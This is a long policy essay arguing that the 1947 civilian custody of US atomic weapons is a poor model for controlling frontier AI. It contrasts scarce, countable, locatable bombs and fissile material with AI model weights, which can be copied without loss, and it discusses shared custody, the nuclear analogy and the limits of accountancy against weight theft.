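# Why Atomic Custody Is a Poor Model for Controlling Frontier AI

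## How atomic custody worked, and what a frontier model is

On 1 January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency led by five presidential appointees, became the owner of the United States' atomic bombs, the plants that produced their explosive material, and the material itself. The armed forces, which would drop the bombs in a war, could get one only if the president ordered the commission to hand it over. This arrangement was called custody, meaning the duty and power to hold something, account for it, protect it and release it only when authorized.

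A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time. Private companies build these models and sell their use to the public, businesses and governments, including armed forces. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is a natural precedent for anyone who thinks these models are too dangerous to leave to their makers or the military, because it kept a new and frightening technology in civilian hands through the first years of the Cold War. How well the precedent applies depends on the statute, but probably more on the physical objects it covered.

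### What Congress put in civilian hands

The Army had built the bomb during the Second World War through the Manhattan Engineer District. In the autumn of 1945 Congress considered a bill that would have let serving officers sit on the board of a new atomic agency and run it from day to day, but the bill failed badly. The U.S. Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) lists the reasons for preferring civilians: scientists would cooperate with them more readily, other countries would view the programme more favourably, and the constitutional tradition put a force of this size under people who answered directly to the president.

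The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* controlled nuclear material from the mine to the finished weapon. Uranium ore could stay in private ownership, but nobody could transfer or export more than a trivial quantity of mined ore without a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. The Act also gave the commission title to all fissile material in the country, including whatever a private laboratory might produce later. Fissile material (the Act calls it "fissionable") is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. The commission became the exclusive owner of every plant that produced it, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. A hospital or university could borrow fissile material but not own it, and could not borrow enough for a weapon. Finally, the Act directed the president to transfer to the commission "all atomic weapons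 and parts thereof", together with the drawings, patents and technical data.

The commission contracted some of this work to private companies. *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes General Electric running the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, and Carbide and Carbon Chemicals running a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Act allowed such contracts but required them to provide for reports to the commission, frequent inspection by its employees and a ban on subcontracting without its consent. A private company could therefore operate the most sensitive plants in the country, as long as it did not own the plants or their product.

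Under Section 6, the commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. Only the president could direct the commission to give weapons or fissile material to the armed forces, in whatever quantity and for whatever purpose he thought the country's defence required. A Military Liaison Committee of officers had a right to full information on anything with a military application. If it objected to something the commission did, the Secretary of War or of the Navy could take the dispute to the president for a final decision. An officer also had to head the commission's Division of Military Application.

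The Act covered custody of atomic weapons but not the authority to use them. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a page on the website The President and the Bomb, points out that Congress formalised the relationship between the civilian and military authorities but wrote nothing about the use of the weapons. In practice, President Harry Truman treated custody and authority over use as closely linked. When James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, asked him in July 1948 to give the armed forces the stockpile, Truman replied that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb, and he turned the request down. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) take the story from Forrestal's record of the meeting in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*.

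### The stockpile in April 1947

The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, went to the White House with his colleagues on the afternoon of 3 April 1947 to report on what they had inherited. Truman read their short paper in front of them. They began it by warning of serious weaknesses and wrote that the supply of bombs was very small, but left the number blank. Lilienthal gave the figure aloud, and Hewlett and Duncan write that the shock showed on the president's face. Truman read on: "None of these bombs is assembled." The civilian teams who used to assemble bombs had broken up, and the military teams meant to replace them had not finished training.

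The Defense Department history puts the number at about 13. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*, a table of declassified figures, also lists 13 for 1947, up from two in 1945 and nine in 1946. The blank in the paper was for the number of bombs with all their necessary parts available, a stricter measure than the stockpile count, so Truman may have heard a smaller number.

The weapons were stored as large, delicate components. The standard weapon was a copy of Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. *Creating the Cold War*, a chapter in a history of the American nuclear weapons complex, gives its diameter as 60 inches and its weight as roughly 10,000 pounds. In a bomb of this type, a shell of shaped high explosive surrounds a ball of plutonium. The whole shell detonates at once and squeezes the plutonium until a runaway chain reaction is possible, and a small device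 at the centre, the initiator, supplies the neutrons that start it. The charges have to fit exactly and fire together or the bomb fizzles, so assembling one took a skilled team.

Early war plans show how tight this limit was. In early 1948 the Air Force began developing an emergency plan named HARROW. Wainstein and colleagues report that its planners could count on two assembly teams for the immediate future, each able to assemble one bomb every 24 to 36 hours. The planners hoped to deliver 30 bombs within the first 30 days of a war, and the two teams would have needed 15 to 23 days for assembly alone. General George Kenney, who commanded the bomber force, wanted to strike with 200 bombs at once, which would have taken the same teams between three and five months to assemble. Assembled bombs also stayed usable only for a limited time, so the earliest would have become unusable long before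 the last was ready. Kenney estimated that even one bomber would need up to five days before it could take off with its weapon.

All this made civilian custody less of a military sacrifice than it looks. The services complained, with some justification, that they lacked instant access to the weapons. But a trained team needed a day or more to assemble a bomb, so it would have been slow to use even in military custody.

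### Why fissile material set the limit

A nuclear explosion needs enough closely packed material whose atoms split when a neutron strikes them and release more neutrons. Natural uranium cannot be used as it is, because more than 99 per cent of it is uranium 238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium 235, which can. Because the two are chemically the same, engineers at Oak Ridge separated them by pumping a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which the slightly lighter uranium 235 passes through a little more easily. At Hanford, three reactors bombarded uranium 238 with neutrons, turning a small part of it into plutonium, which chemists then extracted. Both methods required enormous plants, and in 1947 only the government had them in the United States.

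The supply was worse than the size of the plants suggests. Hewlett and Duncan describe the Hanford reactors as precarious and the extraction process as so wasteful that large quantities of used uranium went into waste tanks. Oak Ridge was running well, but the only wartime weapon to use uranium 235 was the very inefficient design dropped on Hiroshima, so the plant was producing material without a good bomb to use it in. Both sites depended on uranium ore, most of which came from one mine, Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo. The miners would exhaust most of the ore down to 150 metres during 1947, and the mine might then have to close for a year while they sank a new shaft. Britain had also secured half of the ore that arrived between April and December 1946. Walter Zinn, who ran the commission's reactor laboratory near Chicago, thought existing stocks were barely large enough for a modest number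 of weapons.

Some bomb parts were also scarce in the spring of 1947. The report that Truman read mentioned a dangerously small inventory of them, and initiators were a particular worry. For a few months, fissile material may not even have been the tightest constraint. The commission met the shortage of parts by adding a work shift at the existing factory in Dayton, Ohio, and hurrying the construction of a new one nearby. Making more plutonium, however, required more reactors, which took years to build. According to *The United States Nuclear Weapon Program* (Anders, Holl and colleagues, 1983), the commission decided in May 1950 to build reactors at a new site, later fixed at Savannah River in South Carolina, and the first two began production in 1953. The wider expansion that Truman approved in October 1950 cost $1.4 billion, as much as all the facilities that the Manhattan District built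 during the war.

Wainstein and colleagues conclude that "a scarcity of fissionable material conditioned all thinking" about atomic strategy in the first four years. The same scarcity shaped the Act. Congress exempted a research plant from government ownership if it was too small to make enough material for a bomb, and it capped loans of material below that amount. Both rules work only if a weapon needs a certain quantity of a rare substance and an official can tell by weighing whether somebody has that much.

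### Four properties that custody relied on

Atomic custody worked mainly because bomb material was scarce. Every future American bomb had to begin as material from Oak Ridge or Hanford, so the owner of those two sites did not need to watch the rest of the country for rival bomb-makers.

The weapons also came in separable parts. The fissile core of an early bomb, known as the nuclear capsule, was removable, and the bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion until a crew inserted it. One organisation could therefore hold the cores while another held the casings and explosives. Wainstein and colleagues regard this feature as the key to how the custody dispute ended, because it let the government hand weapons over in stages.

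Atomic weapons and their materials could be counted or measured. A bomb is a large object that is either in the storehouse or missing from it, and fissile material can be weighed. The state of the whole arsenal could be written in a blank on a page, so the figure was kept extraordinarily secret. When Robert Bacher, one of the commissioners, gave the stockpile numbers to the AEC's scientific advisers in February 1947, they closed their notebooks before he spoke. Two months later, Truman had Lilienthal write the numbers into a production memorandum in ink and take it away, because Truman thought the memorandum too sensitive for the White House files. This kind of secrecy makes sense only when someone could learn nearly everything from a few figures.

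Lastly, everything had a known location. According to the U.S. Department of Defense history, there were a small number of weapons at a few sites in the United States in the early years, while custody later covered thousands of weapons at hundreds of locations worldwide. There were also few factories. A map of the 1947 production complex in *Creating the Cold War* has ten names on it, including Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, and a handful of plants for explosives, casings and initiators.

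These properties were facts about a young technology, not rules Congress had enacted, and some of them changed quickly. Anders and colleagues write that after tests in the Pacific in 1948, the commission could double its stockpile, and planners began to suspect that the shortage of bombs would end. According to Norris, Cochran and Arkin, production of the first mass-produced bomb began in March 1949. The Energy Department's table lists 13 weapons in 1947, 50 in 1948, 170 in 1949 and 299 in 1950. By 1961 there were 22,229. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, puts the peak at 31,255 warheads in 1967.

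Civilian custody ended in stages over the same years. In the summer of 1950, as war broke out in Korea, Truman let the armed forces take bombs without their nuclear cores to bases overseas, and 89 of them were in Britain by the end of July. On 6 April 1951 he released the first nuclear components, for nine complete bombs, and assigned them personally to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff. These early releases needed no new law, because section 6, which had kept the weapons in civilian hands, also allowed the president to order delivery whenever he judged it necessary. By 1959 the Defense Department had full custody of all the weapons dispersed to Army, Navy and Air Force storage sites, and its history dates the final transfer of the rest to 1966–1967. The President and the Bomb notes that from the Eisenhower years onward the military held nearly every weapon but still could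 not use one without the president's authority, given directly or delegated.

### How a frontier model is made and served

The valuable part of a frontier model is its weights, which are numbers stored in one or more files. Together with the software that runs them, the weights are the working model. Most leading companies do not publish how many weights their models have, but R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is known to have 671 billion. At one byte per weight, that is a little under 700 gigabytes, which fits on a hard drive from an ordinary shop.

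In a model that handles text, the software cuts the text into short pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and turns every token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, with the weights as the multipliers. The last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next. The model can write an essay, a computer program or a plan for a supply convoy this way, one token at a time. Many current models also work with images and sound, and some can operate other software, but the principle is the same.

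Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training starts with random numbers, which produce gibberish. The developer feeds in a passage of real text, lets the model assign probabilities to the next token, and computes an error, L, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that did come next. (The usual choice is L = −log p, where p is that probability.) Calculus then shows, for each weight w, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and by how much. The training program moves every weight a small step in the helpful direction:

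new w = w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. After this procedure is repeated over trillions of tokens, the weights encode grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of what looks like reasoning. The developer chooses the data and the procedure but not what any particular weight represents, and cannot determine everything the model can do by inspecting the file.

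The calculation needs compute, meaning specialised chips and the arithmetic they perform. By a common rule of thumb, training a model that uses all its weights on every token takes six operations per weight per token, and running it takes two. If such a model has 100 billion weights and its developer trains it on 10 trillion tokens, training takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A thousand-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴, not counting the work of reading the question. The developer could therefore produce some thirty billion answers with as many operations as training took. This is why a great many people can use a frontier model but only a few organisations train one.

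After this first stage, a model is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. When asked a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change how it behaves. They use examples of good answers, ratings of better and worse ones, and tasks whose results a computer can check. They usually also train the model to refuse certain requests at this stage. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in the same way as the first stage, normally with far less data and compute, and produces a new version of the file. Anyone with the weights and some suitable chips can fine-tune a model for their own purposes. Some providers also sell fine-tuning as a service to customers who never see the weights.

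Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. A server loads the weights into the memory of its chips, often spread across several because the file is too big for one, and processes requests as they arrive. One such installation cannot serve millions of people, so a large provider runs many identical copies in its own data centres or those of cloud companies. Unlike a bomb, which is destroyed when it is used, the weights are unchanged by use, and each answer consumes only electricity and chip time.

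People reach these models in two main ways. With hosted access, the customer sends text over a network and receives text back while the weights stay on the provider's servers. ChatGPT works like this, and so do the services companies use to build a model into their own products. The provider can require an account, keep records, screen requests and answers, replace the model with a newer version or cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did with R1 and the American company Meta did with its Llama models. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model and run it on owned or rented chips, without a connection to the developer. Hosted and open-weight models may be technically similar, differing only in whether the developer chose to release the weights, and a company can also offer hosted access to a model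 whose weights it has published.

The table below sets the four properties of the 1947 stockpile beside a frontier model.

| Property | Atomic weapons in 1947 | A frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | About 13 weapons; all new fissile material came from two federal sites | Training takes a very large amount of compute; another copy of the weights takes only storage space |
| Separable parts | Fissile core, casing and explosives, which a trained team had to assemble | Weights, software and chips; the chips and much of the software also serve other purposes |
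| Countable units | Whole bombs, and fissile material by weight | One set of weights, in any number of identical copies and fine-tuned versions |
| Known locations | A few storage sites and about ten production sites, all in the United States | Hosted: the data centres that the provider owns or rents. Open-weight: wherever someone has downloaded the file |

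## What custody of a model could mean

In the last week of May 1948, the Military Liaison Committee, which represented the armed forces on atomic matters, met the AEC's commissioners in New Mexico to argue over who should hold the bombs. The committee brought a definition of custody, reproduced in the U.S. Department of Defense history, that listed six duties: accounting for weapons and their components, physically protecting them in storage, inspecting them, repairing components when the custodian could, making weapons available for training combat personnel, and making them available for scientific study that might improve their design, storage or use.

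The committee wanted the armed forces to take over the stockpile, and it described custody as six jobs that a competent organisation could learn. The president kept the decisions to release or use a weapon, so none of the six jobs included them, and the argument in New Mexico was mostly about competence. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, said that soldiers could not learn to recognise where a weapon needed improving. General Kenneth Nichols, who ran the military's atomic weapons organisation, replied that the men who would use a bomb in battle needed experience handling, assembling and repairing it.

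### The six duties applied to a model

To account for a model, a custodian would record every machine that stores the weights, every person who can read them and every fine-tuned version. A company that offers hosted access can do this for its own machines. But copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing as it would if a bomb were stolen, and a record that is accurate for the company's machines can still miss a copy held elsewhere.

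Physical protection still makes sense, although most of it becomes protection of data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping the weights in a few data centres during and after training, and notes that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to build. American companies have so far made some of their security commitments voluntarily, and RAND, a policy research organisation, doubts that self-regulation is adequate when they compete with each other.

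Inspection changes more when the thing in custody is a model. Somebody had to check bombs regularly because they deteriorated in storage. A model's weights do not, and a custodian can confirm that the file is unchanged by computing a checksum, a short number that changes if any part of the file does. Inspectors need to examine the model's behaviour instead. Testers set it tasks to find out whether, for example, it can break into a computer network or help someone make a dangerous virus. They can try only a sample of the possible requests, so a model that passes may still do something alarming when a user words a request in a way nobody tested.

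The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts two proposals, published that year by leading developers, for what should happen when a model fails a test. Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the model's release, while OpenAI's would create an evaluator with no power to block anything. OpenAI's proposal is closer to the inspection duty of 1948, which gave inspectors no say over release.

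A model doesn't wear out, so it needs no repair in the ordinary sense. The nearest equivalent is correcting bad behaviour, either by fine-tuning the model or by adding filters around it. A fine-tuned version needs inspecting again, and fine-tuning a model well takes data and expertise that a government custodian may not have. Bradbury's objection in the atomic case was the same, but it did not hold for long. By 1950 the military had about 1,500 trained people and was already doing the routine maintenance. A government could perhaps train or hire the people it needs again, but they would be learning on a product that its makers replace every few months.

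The duty to make weapons available for training makes little sense for a model. In June 1950 Truman approved the permanent transfer of 90 bomb assemblies, without their nuclear parts, so that crews could practise putting bombs together for days on end at the pace the war plans required. The assemblies were good for training because they were real in every respect except that they could not produce a nuclear explosion. An analyst who practises on a frontier model, by contrast, is already using the working model. A custodian could give trainees a weaker model or withhold some of the model's tools, but then they would not learn what the real one does.

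Scientific study remains necessary, but it now conflicts with the first two duties. Researchers can do some studies by putting questions to the model and reading its answers, but they need the weights themselves to examine how it works internally or how easily fine-tuning removes its safeguards. A bomb that the AEC lent to a laboratory left the storehouse, whereas sending weights to a laboratory creates another copy to count and guard.

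All this assumes that the custodian controls every copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a host's powers over a model do not extend to downloaded copies. Each person who downloads an open-weight model could perform the six duties for their own copy, but nobody can perform them for the model as a whole.

### Five things a custodian might hold

The 1948 definition did not need to say what the custodian held, because everyone knew it was the bomb. What a model's custodian would hold is much less obvious. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, suggests that "nationalization" obscures the more precise questions of custody, release authority, access controls and final decision rights. These and the equipment can all belong to different people. A custodian might hold the weights file, the chips that run it,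 the keys or approvals needed to run it, the power to decide who gets access, or the power to retrain, update or withdraw the model.

Whoever holds the **weights file** in readable form can copy it, run it on any suitable chips, fine-tune it, sell it or publish it. The holder can stop others from getting the file from that source but can't control copies elsewhere. A transfer at Los Alamos shows how this differs from holding a bomb. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that its supercomputer Venado, which had moved to a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research. Keating (2026) reports in a Vox article, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, that an OpenAI representative had brought the weights to the laboratory that May in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. *Teun van der Weij's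 Shortform* quotes the article at length.

In a similar ceremony in July 1945, Brigadier General Thomas Farrell signed a receipt for the plutonium in the first test bomb, formally transferring it from the Los Alamos scientists to the Army. The transfer left the scientists without the plutonium, whereas OpenAI still had o3 after the laboratory received it in the briefcases, and went on selling it to the public.

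The owner of the **chips** can run any model whose weights it has, and can refuse to run a model or switch it off. This gives the owner real power over a large service, which needs many chips, but it does not stop others from running the same weights in their own data centres. Chips are also the most tangible of the five things, which is why Just Security calls compute the most promising lever for democratic control of AI.

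**Keys and approvals** let one party store a model while another decides whether it runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which the chips encrypt the weights during training. The developer can train and test the model in an authorised environment, but the weights are useless anywhere else until an oversight body grants the key. The key holder can delay or prevent a release. It cannot stop the developer's own staff from misusing the model inside that environment, as the paper acknowledges, and it has no control over anyone who already has an unencrypted copy.

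*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a way to protect a model by using some of the weights that matter most to its performance as a key. A leaked copy without those weights is much less useful. But the method assumes that the key is stored safely, and the paper does not test it against an attacker who knows how the designers choose the weights.

Controlling a small but essential part of a weapon can be enough for custody in the atomic sense. In the late 1960s, state National Guard units manned more than half of the air defence sites in the continental United States. They could not legally have custody of the nuclear warheads on their Nike Hercules missiles, so a federal detachment at each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead. The arrangement depended on only one group being able to have the plug at a time. The key to a model's encrypted weights lacks this property,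 because anyone who learns the key can copy it as easily as the weights.

The **decision on access** can belong to a person or organization that never handles the file. The decision-maker can admit a customer, set conditions, or cut the customer off. They can keep a particular person off the hosted service if they know who that person is, but they have to rely on monitoring to learn what an admitted user is doing. They also need whoever runs the servers to enforce their decisions.

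Whoever can **retrain, update or withdraw** a model can change what it does for every user of a hosted service at once. They can add refusals, improve some abilities and weaken others, or end the service. The AEC's engineers could modify the bombs in a storehouse, but they could not alter thousands of weapons around the world in an afternoon. The power to change a model extends only to copies its holder can access. A customer that keeps the weights on an isolated network has to install updates itself, and may decide not to.

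### An example with five holders

Suppose a government wants a frontier model for its ministries and decides that no single body should control it. A national laboratory stores the encrypted weights. A cloud company owns the chips, and a regulator holds the decryption key. An office in the defence ministry decides who gets an account. The developer keeps the right to retrain, update or withdraw the model but has deleted its own copy of the weights.

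At first this looks safer than the AEC, because the laboratory, the cloud company and the regulator can each stop the model from running, the defence office can shut out any user, and none of the five can run it alone. The developer has less power than its title suggests. It can order the model's withdrawal, but it needs the laboratory to delete the file, the regulator to refuse the key or the cloud company to switch the model off.

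When the regulator supplies the key and the model starts, the chips work with decrypted weights. An engineer at the cloud company can copy these weights unless the hardware prevents its owner from reading its memory. The company then has both the weights and the chips, so it no longer needs the key, can give anyone access, and can fine-tune the model. It has acquired all five things, even though the other parties did what they were supposed to do. The developer gets a similar opportunity whenever it retrains the model, because retraining requires readable weights. Keeping the five things separate in a data centre is therefore much harder than separating them in a contract.

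Nobody has custody of the model in the sense that the AEC had custody in 1947. The laboratory has a good claim, since it stores, counts and guards the file, but it cannot inspect the model's behaviour without the key and the chips, and it cannot fix any problems it finds. If custody mainly means releasing something only when authorised, the regulator has the better claim.

In a memorandum he drafted in 1948, Nichols argued that wherever two masters control a single function there is "room for failure to act on an essential matter", usually through confusion rather than ill will. He was making a case for military custody, which Lilienthal rejected, but his warning also applies to shared control of a model. If the model begins giving users dangerous help late on a Sunday, each of the five can reasonably assume that another will deal with it.

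One body can keep custody while others do most of the work. At Site Baker, one of the permanent storage sites for atomic weapons, the AEC had eleven staff in 1950 and the armed forces had about 500. The military did most of the inspection, maintenance and guarding under the AEC's supervision, but the AEC kept custody. A statute could do the same for a model by making one body responsible and treating the rest as its contractors. This would settle who must answer for a failure and who must act when one happens, even on a Sunday night, but it would not help the responsible body recover a copy of the model.

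Real arrangements are less orderly than the example. In 2026 the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, after a warning that reportedly came from Amazon's cloud business. The Cairo Review argues that cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised the decision, and that it remained unclear who had the authority to make it.

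### Whether the nuclear comparison helps

Atomic custody is one part of a larger comparison between AI and nuclear technology. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) observes that the nuclear analogy appears to have become more popular than the many alternatives, which include electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. A congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" the following year. Gibbons finds the analogy useful where it draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. The two decisions are similar in this way even though a bomb and a model are very different objects.

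*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or theory. They fall into four areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The review's main finding is that much of this work does not depend on close similarity between the two technologies, which critics usually say are too different for the lessons to transfer.

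Some authors borrow concepts, such as "mutual assured AI malfunction", which adapts Cold War deterrence to states that threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance in AI. Others look for warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Hatz also counts as a warning the discovery that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. Others use the radical proposals of the 1940s to show that serious people have considered such ideas before, which makes it easier to propose something like an international monopoly on key resources today.

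This is a fair defence of the analogy as a research tool, with two reservations. First, Hatz selected works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case and left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, so the sample was always likely to contain uses for the comparison. Second, a legislator who proposes an atomic energy commission for AI is proposing to copy an institution, rather than borrowing a concept or looking for a warning. Hatz accepts that copying policy requires the two cases to be similar.

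In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn give three reasons not to copy the nuclear approach. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most consequential use of nuclear technology is a weapon. Second, they argue that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, an input that governments can reliably keep from others. The international non-proliferation system works like an export cartel, which must control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Chips come closest, but smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced ones to China. Third, even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on standards bodies and regulators such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US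 Food and Drug Administration.

The argument about inputs is the most damaging to custody, but also the most disputed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. On this measure, chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. This comparison covers only manufacturing, though, and Horowitz and Kahn are also concerned with where goods go after they are sold. Neither figure covers trained weights. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing compute, concede that the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

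The argument about gradual value looks weaker than it did in 2025. Anthropic has since withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and has given it only to selected organisations. A developer that does this treats some level of ability as a threshold. But this threshold differs from the one for a first bomb, because the developer's competitors may be a few months from crossing it too.

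Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that nuclear technology has "hard lines" between peaceful and military use, because a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel. US nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries rely on this separation. A model has no such line, because the system that helps a chemist design a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

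The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich thinks this kind of argument oversimplifies nuclear history. Her paper *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that most proliferation crises were disputes about where to draw the line. Governments and experts negotiated the thresholds, which the technology did not determine, and adopted the instruments that states would accept rather than the most foolproof ones. France, for example, has for decades extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel to make more fuel, a process that Klyman and Piliero treat as military. So the lack of an obvious line for AI in 2026 does not prove that nobody can draw one.

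Röhrlich's reply is right about the history, but it leaves out an advantage the negotiators had. They could state any line in kilograms of material or as a percentage of uranium 235, and an inspector could measure whether a country had crossed it. Even with those units available, definitions are among the most troublesome and most important parts of nuclear verification, according to *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026). Officials who want a comparable line for models must first decide what to measure. They could use training compute, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. Another option is scores on tests of dangerous abilities, but those depend on which tests the officials choose and how hard the testers try.

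## Counting and guarding a file that can be copied

Fissile material can be weighed, so an inspector can find out whether any is missing even if nobody saw it leave. This procedure, called material accountancy, resembles stocktaking in a shop. Accounting was the first of the six duties of 1948, and copying defeats it more completely than it defeats the other five.

### How an inspector finds missing plutonium

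The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, inspects civilian nuclear plants around the world to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Its accounts start with a boundary, which the plant's operator draws so that staff can measure everything that crosses it and, when necessary, everything inside it. The staff take stock on a set day, record every receipt and shipment over the following months, and then take stock again. From the records they can work out how much should be there the second time. The difference between that figure and what they find is the unaccounted material:

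unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If the staff find only 82 kg, the sum is

100 + 20 − 30 − 82 = 8 kg

The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that somebody could make a bomb. For uranium 235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium 235), the figure is 25 kg. Both figures allow for material lost during manufacture. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that they are about eight times too high and should be roughly 1 kg and 3 kg. Inspectors would then need much better measurements, but their calculation would be the same.

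A gap of 8 kg can arise without theft. In a store of sealed containers, the balance should be exactly zero, and any other result means something is wrong, even if it is only a clerical error. A plant that handles powders and liquids rarely gets zero, because material sticks to pipes and filters and every measurement is slightly off. The IAEA expects an error in the balance of about 0.2 per cent at a uranium enrichment plant and 1 per cent at a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel.

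Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a gap should raise the alarm. Say the measurement error in the example has a standard deviation of 2 kg and follows a bell curve, and the inspectors set the alarm at 6 kg. If nothing is missing, errors alone will produce a gap that large in about one balance out of 740. If 8 kg really has gone, the measured gap will scatter around 8 kg, and it will stay below 6 kg only when the error is more than one standard deviation in the thief's favour. The chance of an alarm is

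P(Z > (6 − 8)/2) = P(Z > −1) ≈ 84%

where Z is the error in standard deviations.

A thief can lower the risk of detection by stealing gradually. Taking 2 kg in each of four accounting periods carries about a 2 per cent risk of an alarm each time, or about 9 per cent over all four if the errors are independent. Inspectors therefore also add up the balances over several periods. Losses are harder to detect at large plants. If a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium between two stocktakings, a 1 per cent error is 8 kg, so enough for a bomb could go missing without exceeding the normal error.

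The IAEA supplements its accounting with seals and cameras, and it times its inspections by how soon a thief could use the material. It estimates that turning plutonium metal into bomb parts would take 7 to 10 days. For low-enriched uranium, which a bomb-maker would first have to enrich further, it estimates 3 to 12 months.

Accountancy has faults, but it gives the custodian a second chance to detect a theft. A thief may bribe the guard and disable the camera in March, but the plutonium will still be missing when inspectors visit in December. To hide the loss, he would have to falsify the records, put dummy items in the store or borrow material from another plant during the inspection, and the IAEA tells its inspectors to expect all of these.

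### The same sum for a file

Now put a model's weights inside the boundary. A developer opens the year with 40 authorised copies on its servers, makes 10 more, deletes 5 and finds 45 at the end:

40 + 10 − 5 − 45 = 0

In November an engineer copied one of the files to a drive and took it home. The original stayed where it was, so the balance is still zero, and it would be zero however many copies the engineer had made.

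Better measurement would not help. The developer can use checksums to confirm that all 45 files are intact to the last digit, which is more exact than any stocktaking at a plutonium plant. But copying leaves the files unchanged, so the checksums match whether or not the engineer stole a copy, and no alarm level would catch the theft. The chance of an alarm does not rise with the amount copied, whereas in the plutonium example above it rises from 16 per cent for a loss of 4 kg to 98 per cent for a loss of 10 kg.

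There is no obvious significant quantity either. A thief needs only one complete copy to make more. Some proposals count compute instead, which Ansari considers easier to detect and quantify than trained models (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). But as Kamel points out in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (2024), a significant quantity of compute would keep changing, because better algorithms alter how much compute a given ability requires.

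Stocktaking is still worth doing. An unauthorised copy on the developer's own machines would show up as a surplus, which the IAEA would record as a negative amount of unaccounted material. A large company might well find a few forgotten copies this way. But the search covers only the company's own machines, and a stolen copy is probably elsewhere.

The remaining option is to watch the boundary by recording who reads the files and how much data goes out. These records are the equivalent of the seals and cameras at a nuclear plant, but there are no material accounts to back them up, so if they miss a copy, no later count will reveal it.

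The size of the file helps the guards a little, because they can limit how fast data leaves the building. An illustrative file of one terabyte contains 8 trillion bits, so an ordinary data-centre link carrying 10 gigabits per second can move it in about 13 minutes. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes copying such files as trivial for somebody with unthrottled access. If the only connection out of the building carried one megabit per second, the same transfer would take about three months, and somebody might notice. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights.

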